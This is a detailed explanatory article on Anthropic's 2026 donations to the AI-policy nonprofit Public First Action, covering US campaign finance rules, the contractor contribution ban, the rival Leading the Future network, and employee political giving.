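# Anthropic's second $20 million donation to Public First Action

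## How companies can and cannot pay for US political campaigns

On 21 July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a US nonprofit that campaigns for legal duties on AI developers, such as testing and disclosure, to reduce serious harm. This followed a gift of the same size in February and brought Anthropic's total to $40 million. Anthropic (2026) wrote that Public First Action may spend both gifts only on public education and policy work, and may not use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

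Elections are a large part of what Public First Action's wider network does. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the group in late 2025, and three committees tied to it spend money to help elect candidates who favour AI regulation. US law treats money very differently depending on which organisation holds it, who gave it and what it pays for. News reports about the donations often did not make these distinctions.

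When it made its first donation, Anthropic (2026) called for more openness about how companies building frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) manage risk. It also opposed letting a federal law or rule override state AI laws, known as preemption, unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

### Giving to a candidate and spending for one

The 2026 midterms fell halfway through the president's four-year term. Voters chose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. In most states, each party first picked its nominee in a primary held between March and September, and the nominees then competed in the general election on 3 November. Where one party dominates a district, its primary often decides who wins the seat.

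A contribution is money, goods or services given to a candidate's campaign, and the candidate decides how to use it. The law caps contributions from individuals at $3,500 per election. Because the primary and the general count as separate elections, one person may give a candidate up to $7,000 over the two-year cycle, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). Companies may not contribute at all, under a ban whose first version Congress passed in 1907. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, applies the ban to all incorporated bodies, and its *Who can and can't contribute* explicitly lists nonprofit corporations among them.

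Independent expenditures have no upper limit. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines them as spending on a message that openly urges people to elect or defeat an identifiable candidate, made without cooperating with that candidate or a political party. Regardless of the sponsor's intent, a message meets the first part of this definition if it uses words such as "Smith for Congress", or if a reasonable person could read it only as a call to vote for or against someone.

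The group must also act independently of the campaign. If it coordinates an advertisement with the campaign, the cost counts as a contribution, which would be illegal for a group that runs on company money. To decide whether an advertisement was coordinated, the FEC looks at who paid, what the message contained and how the two sides dealt with each other. The last part of the test is met if the candidate requested the advertisement or the two sides had a substantial discussion about the campaign's plans. It can also be met if they share a consultant who worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days and passes on information from that work.

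The coordination rules have broad exceptions, however. A group may use any information a candidate has posted on a public website. It may also ask candidates for their positions on legislation, and a reply does not count as coordination if it does not discuss the campaign's plans or needs. An AI policy group can therefore ask candidates about a bill and spend millions of dollars supporting those whose answers it likes, while remaining legally independent.

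During the campaign, on 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the caps on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). Other existing restrictions on coordinated spending remain, according to *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump.

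Companies have been free to pay for independent expenditures only since January 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Citizens United v. FEC* that Congress could not ban them from doing so. Two months later, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the law could not limit contributions to committees that make only independent expenditures. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) traces the super PAC to this ruling. Neither decision lifted the ban on company contributions to candidates, and federal contractors and foreign nationals still may not make independent expenditures.

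Issue advertising addresses a policy question without asking for a vote. It can still name a politician, typically by praising or criticising an officeholder and urging viewers to contact them. Such advertising traditionally fell outside campaign finance law. In 2002 Congress extended the law to broadcast, cable and satellite messages that refer to a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. The law calls these electioneering communications. For the 2026 general election, the 60-day window opened on 4 September. Since *Citizens United*, companies may pay for these messages too, but the sponsor has to report them once their cost passes $10,000 in a year.

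### Nonprofits, super PACs and traditional PACs

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of tax-exempt advocacy nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. A super PAC (political action committee) exists to make independent expenditures. A traditional PAC may give to candidates directly. The sums below are limits from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025).

| | 501(c)(4) organisation | Super PAC | Traditional PAC |
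|---|---|---|---|
| May raise | Unlimited sums, including from companies | Unlimited sums, including from companies | $5,000 a year from each individual; no company money |
| May lobby for laws | Without limit, if it serves the group's purpose | Not its function | Not its function |
| May make independent expenditures | Yes, if election work is not its primary activity | Yes, without limit | Yes, without limit |
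| May give to candidates | No, if incorporated | No | $5,000 per election if it qualifies as a multicandidate PAC, otherwise $3,500 |
| Must name donors publicly | Generally not | Yes, above $200 a year | Yes, above $200 a year |

The entry on primary activity is the least certain in the table. A 501(c)(4) organisation exists to promote "social welfare", which does not include campaigning for candidates. The IRS, the federal tax authority, still allows some election work as long as it is not the group's main activity, but no rule sets the permitted share. The legislative attorney Chung (2025) writes in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* that the answer depends on the facts of each case, including how much money goes to each activity, how staff and volunteers spend their time, and what purposes the work serves. In 2013 the IRS proposed firmer rules. It received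 a record number of public comments but never finished the rules, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. Some courts use a stricter test, under which a group may have no "substantial" purpose outside social welfare, though Chung finds little case law on how this affects political activity.

Donors can restrict what their donations may pay for. Under this test, a restricted donation that never pays for a campaign advertisement can still let a nonprofit spend more of other donors' money on campaign advertisements. Suppose a nonprofit receives $40 million that it may spend only on education and lobbying, and another $40 million with no conditions. If spending were the only measure, the group could spend nearly all of the second sum on elections before election work became its larger activity. Without the first sum, it could spend only about half of the second. The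 size of this effect in practice is hard to say, because spending is only one of several factors.

Tax does less to limit election spending, because a 501(c)(4) organisation owes 21 per cent of either that spending or its net investment income, whichever is smaller. A group that spends $10 million on elections and earns $100,000 on its investments would owe $21,000.

### What the public gets to see

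Both kinds of PAC must publish the name, address, occupation and employer of everyone who gives them more than $200 in a year. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) used FEC filings released in mid-July to report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May 2026. The super PAC could spend that money for or against candidates, which Public First Action may not do with Anthropic's $40 million.

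A 501(c)(4) organisation tells the IRS the size of each large gift, but since 2020 it has not had to name the donor. It keeps the names in its own records in case the IRS asks. It must also list every political organisation it paid, and how much, in an annual return open to the public. A transfer from a nonprofit to a super PAC therefore appears in the filings of both, but those filings usually don't identify the nonprofit's donors. This is why such funding is called "dark money", a label Urwin applies to Public First's nonprofit arm in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*.

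However, a nonprofit that itself spends more than $250 in a year on independent expenditures must report them and name the donors who gave over $200 to further such spending. The FEC once interpreted this rule to require naming only people who had paid for the particular advertisement being reported. A 2018 court ruling, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* (2019), threw out that interpretation, and an appeals court agreed in 2020. A similarly narrow regulation for electioneering communications survived in court, so donors who give to the general funds of a group that buys those ads can often stay anonymous.

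Neither duty seems to apply to a gift that the donor has barred from all election use. The public knows about Anthropic's donations because Anthropic announced them.

The public learns about spending much sooner than it learns about donors. Anyone who spends $10,000 or more on independent expenditures in a race must report it within 48 hours. In the last weeks before the vote, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Each advertisement must also state who paid for it and that no candidate authorised it. Viewers therefore learn the name of a committee, but they may learn nothing about where it got its money.

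### Following one corporate dollar

Suppose a company wants Congress to pass an AI bill and has a dollar to spend on it.

The simplest way is to fund issue advertising. The company gives money to a 501(c)(4) organisation, which buys a television ad about a bill and perhaps asks viewers to ring their senator. No limit applies to the donation or to spending on the ad, and the company need not be named. Such advertising can be closely connected to an election. Urwin reported that in early 2026 Public First planned a television campaign to thank Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who was then running for governor, for her work on technology policy. Thanking a candidate does not ask viewers to vote for her, though she would presumably welcome the ad.

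On the second route, the nonprofit passes the dollar to a super PAC, which spends it on an advertisement that tells people how to vote. This is also legal, provided election work does not become the nonprofit's primary activity and the donor has not forbidden this use of the money. The company could also give directly to the super PAC, but its name would then appear in the FEC's records. Anthropic's condition closes this route only for its own money. On 30 June 2026, before the second donation, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given only the original $20 million. At least three quarters of the total therefore came from donors not bound by Anthropic's condition.

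The third route, giving directly to a candidate, is illegal, and so are the obvious indirect ways of doing it. The company may not pay staff a bonus to cover their contributions, according to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to a party committee*, and it may not sell services to a political committee at a special discount. It may set up a traditional PAC in its own name and pay for the office and fundraising, but the money that reaches candidates has to come from people who gave it voluntarily. A PAC that gives a candidate the full $5,000 in both the primary and the general election contributes $10,000, so it would need 2,000 candidates to spend $20 million.

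Super PACs "do not make contributions to candidates", in the FEC's words. They can buy advertising in support of a candidate, but the candidate has no say over the script and cannot use the money to hire staff or rent an office. Press accounts have often described this kind of spending as if it were money given to candidates. Bloomberg Government's headline on Anthropic's first donation was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), although no candidate could lawfully have received any of it. After the second donation, Reuters wrote in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) that committees linked to Public First Action "give money to candidates" and had "donated to" three of them, Pete Ricketts, Brian Poindexter and Kevin Hern.

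No one could fully enforce these rules at any point in the 2026 campaign. The FEC has six seats and needs four members to act, but by October it had only two, according to CBS News' *The nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). By 2 December it had gone 19 months without the quorum it needs even to meet about possible violations, its longest such stretch in half a century, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). Hundreds of political figures faced cases before the commission, and the Times expected dozens of the complaints to be dismissed.

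## August 2025 to January 2026: two rival AI political groups are founded

Leading the Future, the first large political network devoted to AI, announced its launch on 25 August 2025, more than a year before the midterms. It had more than $100 million in commitments and planned to spend on candidates from both parties, according to the launch statement reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Its first backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity.

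The money came in more slowly than the launch statement might suggest. The super PAC had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), and the network still had $49.6 million in the bank. The venture capital firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had each given $12.5 million. By August 2026 the two had together given at least $50 million, and the Brockmans at least $25 million.

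OpenAI does not donate to political committees, according to Deseret News (2026), and the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, though Urwin wrote that the group had received millions from OpenAI. But OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, held talks with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs before the launch, and he has also advised Brockman on political spending. Perplexity may not spend on elections because it is a government contractor, and the $100,000 came from a legally separate entity called Perplex AI, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

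Two political consultants run the network. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Republicans. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and later chief of staff to New York governor Andrew Cuomo. The network has a super PAC for each party, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats, and a 501(c)(4) organisation called Build American AI. According to the launch statement, the nonprofit side would develop policy, score legislators and answer critics.

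### The Fairshake model

Vlasto was also a spokesperson for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC in the 2024 elections, which Lehane had helped to launch. The industry spent more than $130 million on the general elections, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. It helped Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat. It also supported two winning Democratic Senate candidates, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who both later voted for a major cryptocurrency bill.

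The blogger danieleth explained in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the advertisements avoid the industry's issue and instead praise or attack a candidate over things voters already care about, such as healthcare or inflation. The method therefore does not depend on winning voters over to the industry's view. Voters may never learn why the money was spent, but other politicians do, and they can work out the consequences of voting against the industry. Backing both parties gives the industry allies whoever controls Congress.

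It is hard to say how much Fairshake's money contributed to Brown's defeat, since Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points on the same day. But the method works as long as politicians believe the money was decisive. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that a single junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law. White expected the winning side to use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates".

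Leading the Future's first two candidate ads, in December 2025, followed the model only in part. Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that American Mission's ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House in Texas, praised a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly. Think Big's ad attacked Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, mainly for supporting state AI regulation. The attack on Bores took a risk that the crypto ads had avoided, because it told voters that AI regulation was at stake in the race.

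Build American AI appeared to borrow another tool from the crypto campaign. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group run by a vice president of Moffatt's firm, had scored candidates on their support for the industry. Build American AI sent candidates a similar questionnaire about AI policy, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

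Bores had sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on the safety of frontier models. It requires only large developers to publish information on their safeguards and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after lawmakers agreed to narrow it.

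The AI industry feared that more states would pass such laws. A company that sells the same model nationwide might then have to meet different rules in each state. Think Big warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" in its advertisement against Bores, and the Trump administration argued that state regulation could hold back an industry important to national security.

Congress could settle the matter by preempting state AI laws, but companies lobbying for light regulation failed twice in 2025 to get it to act. In May the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Late in the year, Republican leaders tried unsuccessfully to revive the idea in the annual defence bill.

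Build American AI ran a $10 million advertising campaign for preemption. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, was at the White House shortly before Trump publicly endorsed preemption in November, according to Transformer. (Leamer says Transformer's funders are on an "ideological crusade" against American leadership in AI.) On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so this one directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

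The two sides disagreed about what should happen to state laws while no national rules existed. Few people on either side objected to national rules themselves. Leading the Future said it wanted a "clear, consistent national framework". Public First Action has accused it of using that language in public while privately fighting any regulation. Congress had no agreed federal standard ready in 2025, so the moratorium, if passed, would have suspended state rules without imposing comparable federal duties on frontier developers.

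The dispute also divided Republicans. In early 2026, Republican-controlled Utah tried to require developers to disclose the risks of new models, but the Trump administration stopped the attempt. Stewart, who had represented Utah in Congress for a decade, told Deseret News he was "disappointed" by the administration's move to prevent state regulation.

### Carson and Stewart found Public First Action

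Carson and Stewart announced their own group on 25 November 2025, three months after Leading the Future's launch. According to a news summary by the Institute for Family Studies, they announced an organisation called Public First and two super PACs, one for each party. The Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values PAC, registered with the FEC the same day, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of White's project tracking technology companies' political spending.

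Some accounts date the founding to December, most likely because the third super PAC, which supports candidates of both parties, registered only on 12 December. It took the name Public First, which news reports were already using for the nonprofit. It is less clear when the nonprofit incorporated, but it must have done so by 24 December, when Public First Action, Inc. gave $50,000 to the network's super PACs.

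| | Leading the Future | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 25 August 2025 | 25 November 2025 |
| Central organisation | Leading the Future, a super PAC | Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation |
| Republican super PAC | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC, led by Stewart |
| Democratic super PAC | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by Carson |
| Other main affiliate | Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) organisation | Public First PAC, for both parties |
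| Funds announced at first | More than $100 million | $50 million |

Carson heads Public First Action, according to CNBC (2026), and Stewart is its chairman. Citation Needed names no separate leader for Public First PAC. The three super PACs are formally connected. In August 2026, Defending Our Values PAC listed the other two in its *Statement of Organization* (2026), in the section for affiliated committees and similar bodies.

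Both networks include a nonprofit and super PACs, but they raise money differently. Leading the Future's donors give mainly to super PACs, which must name them, and super PAC money then funds the network's nonprofit. Public First Action raises money as a nonprofit and passes some of it to its super PACs. In January 2026, the public could therefore see how much Andreessen and Horowitz had given to Leading the Future, but had no comparable list of donors for Public First Action.

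Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reportedly said in September 2025 that the company was "actively working" on a super PAC strategy, two months before Carson and Stewart went public. Shortly after their announcement, danieleth wrote that the potential donors seemed to include early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, and perhaps Anthropic itself. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still the nonprofit's only publicly named donor in April 2026. By then Public First Action had moved at least $5.5 million into its super PACs. Because Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in federal elections, Transformer concluded that this money came from other donors, whom the group declined to identify.

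Both founders were already working on AI policy. Carson, a former Defense Department official, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit he started with the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend in March 2024. He and the group spent much of 2025 campaigning against the moratorium on state AI laws, a measure that Leading the Future's allies wanted.

Stewart also had a professional interest in the subject. After leaving Congress in 2023, he became president of Skyline Capitol, a lobbying firm. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) shows that he was a registered lobbyist for AI Policy Network Inc., a nonprofit, from April 2025. Its listed subjects include "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He continued to lobby after founding Public First Action. The firm's *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed in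 July, lists him among those who lobbied Congress that spring on AI bills, including measures on chip exports and AI's effect on jobs.

### Why each group says it exists

Leading the Future presents itself as defending American technological leadership. In its launch statement, the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or let China overtake the United States in AI, and to oppose the people who support them. Its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told NOTUS that some groups "want to open the door for China to dominate artificial intelligence".

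That description does not fit Stewart well. He sat on the House China Task Force, and he told Deseret News that no one understood better than he did how important it was to beat China. He traced his concern about AI to his years on the House Intelligence Committee, which helped approve Project Maven, a programme to bring AI into military intelligence. He said he wanted to protect privacy and children, and to have models tested before release so the government knows what threats they pose.

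Carson describes Public First Action mainly as protection for politicians. He told NOTUS that the group aimed to show them they could discuss AI policy without fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep". The group was founded to weaken this threat, on which the Fairshake model depends. Legislators who support regulation may still face millions of dollars in hostile advertising, but they can now hope for help responding to it.

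Carson thought his side would need only half as much money as its opponents. He told NOTUS that his side had $50 million and 85 per cent of public opinion, while the other had $100 million and 15 per cent. Polls also found that most people favoured AI rules, though they didn't confirm his exact figures. In a Gallup poll from September 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. But people can favour a policy without basing their vote on it, and Fairshake had succeeded by campaigning on other subjects.

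Danieleth, who supports regulation, gave several more reasons why the smaller fund might be enough. The first advertisements in a primary make an unknown candidate familiar and later ones add less, so doubling the spending does not double the effect. Spending by two rival groups would also draw attention to AI and make voters more likely to consider it when choosing a candidate. And Leading the Future would probably have to spread its money over more causes, such as data centres and energy supply, which Public First could leave alone. The prediction held for data centres, at least. In June 2026, Deseret News reported that Defending Our Values PAC was neutral on them, even as they became contentious in Utah's primaries.

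## February to June 2026: Anthropic's first $20 million and the limits on its use

Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026, less than three months after Carson and Stewart announced the group. Anthropic argued mainly that AI was improving faster than lawmakers were responding. It wrote that it had redesigned a difficult hiring test for software engineers several times because successive AI models beat it. It warned that people could use AI for cyberattacks and perhaps to make dangerous weapons, and that powerful models might take harmful actions their users neither wanted nor controlled. It also cited a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

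Besides transparency and limits on preemption, Anthropic wanted export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at what it considered the most immediate serious dangers, AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It denied that these policies would serve its own business, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. It added that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, sparing smaller competitors.

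Anthropic also gave a political reason, writing that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations that opposed such policies, that few organised efforts existed on the other side, and that Public First Action was "working to fill that gap". Anthropic did not name Leading the Future, but that network, which spent its money on elections, was the obvious example. Anthropic did not promise to support candidates or mention any limit on using its gift to do so.

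### Reporters assume the money is for elections

Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation*, a Reuters story published the same day, reported that Anthropic would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates" who supported regulation. Rozen attributed this to the company's statement, but the statement does not contain the word "candidates". Bloomberg Government also ran a headline about money for candidates, though its article more accurately described the recipient as an advocacy group that was backing congressional candidates. However, the article presented the gift as a counterweight to Leading the Future, which planned to spend $125 million that year to fill Congress with allies.

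Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* was more careful and mentioned the group's super PACs separately from the gift. But the other interpretation prevailed. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a committee backed by Anthropic, Jobs and Democracy PAC, was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores.

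Reporters had some reason to connect the gift with elections, because Public First Action announced two advertising campaigns the same day. The nonprofit itself would run ads supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, and highlighting her work on children's online safety. Defending Our Values PAC would run ads supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who was seeking re-election, and highlighting his support for chip export controls. Public First Action did not disclose what the campaigns would cost, or how much it had raised beyond Anthropic's $20 million.

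### Transformer discovers the restriction

The assumption stood for two months, until mid-April, when Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* quoted an Anthropic spokesperson: "Anthropic restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections." The spokesperson added that the gift was "exclusively" for the group's mission to educate the public about AI policy and promote safe and responsible AI. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had previously disclosed this restriction, and Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer had reported on the assumption that the money would support election work.

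The April statement is consistent with the February announcement but adds conditions on the money. In February, Anthropic described Public First Action as a group that would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. In April, an Anthropic spokesperson described much the same purpose, but said the money was "exclusively" for that purpose and could not be used for federal elections.

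By July, Anthropic was describing the condition as covering state and local races too. Because governor is a state office, Anthropic's money could have paid for the Blackburn ads under the April wording but not under the July wording, at least if the ads were meant to help elect her. Anthropic may have tightened the condition after April, or its spokesperson may have described only the part that concerned federal law.

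A strict ban on influencing elections still allows some advertising about politicians. Public First Action had recently run ads telling viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Transformer noted that such an ad may not count as political activity under the tax rules. Whether Anthropic's money could pay for one depends on how the terms of the gift define "influence", and those terms are not public.

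Transformer also tried to find out how much Public First Action could spend on elections. In February Carson had told the New York Times that his group had raised nearly $50 million. The group's spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, did not answer when Transformer asked whether Carson meant the nonprofit or the super PACs. He also did not give a current total for any of them or say what share of the nonprofit's money could be spent on elections. If Carson's figure included Anthropic's gift, the group had at most about $30 million for federal elections, and less if other donors had also set conditions.

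The super PACs had reported spending $3.48 million by then, but FEC filings showed only one gift to them, $50,000 from the nonprofit in December. Later filings revealed $5.5 million in transfers from the nonprofit. Dates collected by Citation Needed suggest that it sent this money between 17 and 24 February, within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and another $3 million on 16 April.

Transformer argued that the confusion had probably helped Public First Action. A group that seemed to have Anthropic's wealth behind its election work looked like a credible opponent to Leading the Future, which could attract other donors and reassure politicians who feared being attacked for supporting regulation. The argument is plausible but hard to test without knowing why the other donors gave.

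Transformer also concluded that the group might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger", which proved too pessimistic. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by 30 June, and Axios reported that $20 million of that had arrived in the previous ten days. Organisers attributed the surge to a growing backlash against spending by pro-AI super PACs. By Citation Needed's count, the super PACs in Public First Action's network went on to spend at least $23.3 million on congressional races. The group therefore had money for elections, though it remained unclear how much of the $80 million it could use for them.

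### The ban on political money from government contractors

Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether its donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. The ban, section 30119 of title 52 of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who sells goods, services, land or buildings to the federal government under a contract paid with money appropriated by Congress. Contractors may not "directly or indirectly" give or promise anything of value to a party, committee or candidate, or to "any person for any political purpose or use". The ban lasts from the start of contract negotiations until the work is complete or the negotiations end, whichever is later.

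The federal ban on contractor contributions does not apply to state and local elections, according to the FEC regulations in the eCFR's *Federal Contractors*. Contractors may also pay to set up and run a traditional PAC that collects money from their staff. Their shareholders, officers and employees may give as much of their own money as anyone else.

Congress passed the ban in 1940 to stop companies from buying government business with political donations. Lincoln explains in *The Case for Requiring Federal Contractors to Disclose Their Secret Political Contributions*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, that the ban made little difference to companies for most of its history because other laws already barred them from spending on federal elections. When *Citizens United* freed companies to spend in 2010, the ban put those with federal contracts at a disadvantage. A federal appeals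 court unanimously upheld it in 2015. In the court's opinion, Judge Merrick Garland cited a consultant who had told the Senate's Watergate investigators that his future government contracts seemed to depend on contributing to President Nixon's re-election.

A contractor's gift to a super PAC falls under the ban, and the FEC has punished several contractors for making one. But it has not applied the ban to gifts to 501(c) organisations, according to Lincoln and the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election law. Lincoln suggests this may be because the FEC generally does not learn of these gifts. The FEC might also hold that a 501(c) organisation is by definition not a political organisation, so a gift to one cannot be a political contribution. Lincoln finds this arguably inconsistent, since some nonprofits pass money directly to the super PACs they work with.

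The law seems broad enough to cover some of these gifts. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for Public Citizen, said that a contractor would still break the law if it gave money to a nonprofit and earmarked it for a super PAC. It is less clear whether the law covers a gift made without instructions that the nonprofit later decides to spend on an election. A donor who forbids election use has the best defence, because the gift's terms rule out the purpose that the law prohibits.

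Donations through nonprofits are also hard to detect. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility and federal contractor, gave about $60 million through nonprofits to benefit the speaker of the Ohio House, who helped pass a bailout for the company's nuclear plants. In a 2017 presentation, a FirstEnergy executive called 501(c) groups its "preferred manner of giving" because they did not have to disclose their donors. The case concerned bribery in state politics rather than the contractor ban, but it shows how much a company can give this way before the public finds out. Federal prosecutors published evidence that included secretly recorded phone calls.

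The FEC has often failed to act even on obvious violations. In *Government Contractors Are Making Political Contributions, Despite Longstanding Ban*, Shaw (2019) counted at least seven companies with active federal contracts that gave to PACs in the 2018 election cycle. In the next cycle, the Hamilton Company gave $300,000 to a super PAC while it was a contractor, and the FEC fined it $56,000. Holman has filed many complaints about contractors who allegedly gave indirectly, but none has led to enforcement.

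Without a quorum, the FEC could not have acted against Anthropic in 2026 or issued an official opinion on whether the company's gift was legal. By December the commission had a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of which were approaching the five-year limit for bringing them (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). On 1 December a Senate committee approved two nominees who would restore the quorum if confirmed. A gift made in February 2026 would still be recent enough for them to examine.

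### Why Anthropic may have restricted its gift

Before Anthropic donated, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* pointed out that the Defense Department had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and warned that Anthropic could use Carson's nonprofit to fund super PACs anonymously. Neither Carson nor a spokesperson for the group would promise to refuse money from Anthropic, and Anthropic did not respond when asked whether it would donate. Anthropic later funded the nonprofit publicly and, by its own account, on terms that kept the money out of federal elections.

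Anthropic did not give the contractor ban as its reason for those terms, either in its statement to Transformer or in its July announcement. It is still reasonable to infer that the ban led to the restriction, because Anthropic revealed the condition in response to a question about the ban. The condition, as the spokesperson first described it, also applied to the same elections as the ban, which covers federal races but not state or local ones.

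But the ban may not be the whole explanation. Going by the FEC's past practice, Anthropic could probably have given the money without conditions and gone unpunished. The July wording also covers state and local races, which federal law does not require. Anthropic may have wanted to stay out of contests between candidates, or to have a rule that was easy to explain.

Anthropic's position as a contractor also became less clear in the spring. The company and the Pentagon could not agree on limits to military use of its models. According to BCLP, a law firm that drafted a court brief supporting Anthropic, the government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. A California court temporarily blocked one of the two designations.

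Accounts differ on what happened to the contract. Oramas (2026), in *Anthropic Launches “AnthroPAC,” Escalating Its Role in US AI Politics*, described it as cancelled by early April, but according to BCLP's summary of Anthropic's complaint, Anthropic alleged that the government had retaliated instead of cancelling. A cancellation after 12 February would not have changed the law that applied to the first gift, but it could have mattered for the second. Anthropic kept a restriction on the second gift, although the ban would not have required one if Anthropic had no federal contracts left by July and was not negotiating for any.

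### AnthroPAC and the personal donations

Anthropic's staff could still pay for election work, and the company gave them a way to pool their money. On 3 April, shortly before Transformer's story, it registered a traditional PAC called AnthroPAC. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that the PAC would give to candidates from both parties and rely on voluntary contributions from employees, each subject to the usual limit of $5,000 a year.

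AnthroPAC remained small, having raised $403,937 by 14 October, according to FEC data in Transformer's *AnthroPAC*. Individual contributions were capped at $5,000, so at least 81 people must have contributed. Co-founder Jack Clark and the researcher Jan Leike were among those who gave the maximum. By 1 December the PAC had given candidates $198,250, about 1 per cent of what Anthropic gave Public First Action in February. Unlike that gift, this money went directly to campaigns.

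Individuals gave much larger sums. In May and June 2026, Amodei and five employees donated a total of $3,154,900 to Public First PAC, according to FEC records collected by Citation Needed.

| Donor | Position at Anthropic | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 4 May | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | Member of technical staff | 8 June | $999,900 |
| Jan Leike | Member of technical staff | 8 June | $400,000 |
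| Nicholas Joseph | Member of technical staff | 10 June | $250,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Member of technical staff | 11 June | $500,000 |
| Adam Jermyn | Research scientist | 22 June | $5,000 |

The super PAC raised roughly $3.4 million from April to June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and these gifts made up more than 90% of it. Almost all the rest came from a Google DeepMind employee, who gave $250,000, according to the Washington Examiner. The super PAC transferred about $3.3 million during the same three months and had $494,000 left at the end of June.

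Citation Needed describes Public First PAC as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". For those three months, the description is accurate only if "Anthropic" means the people who work there. The law treats their money as separate from the company's, though voters may see less difference when the donor is the chief executive.

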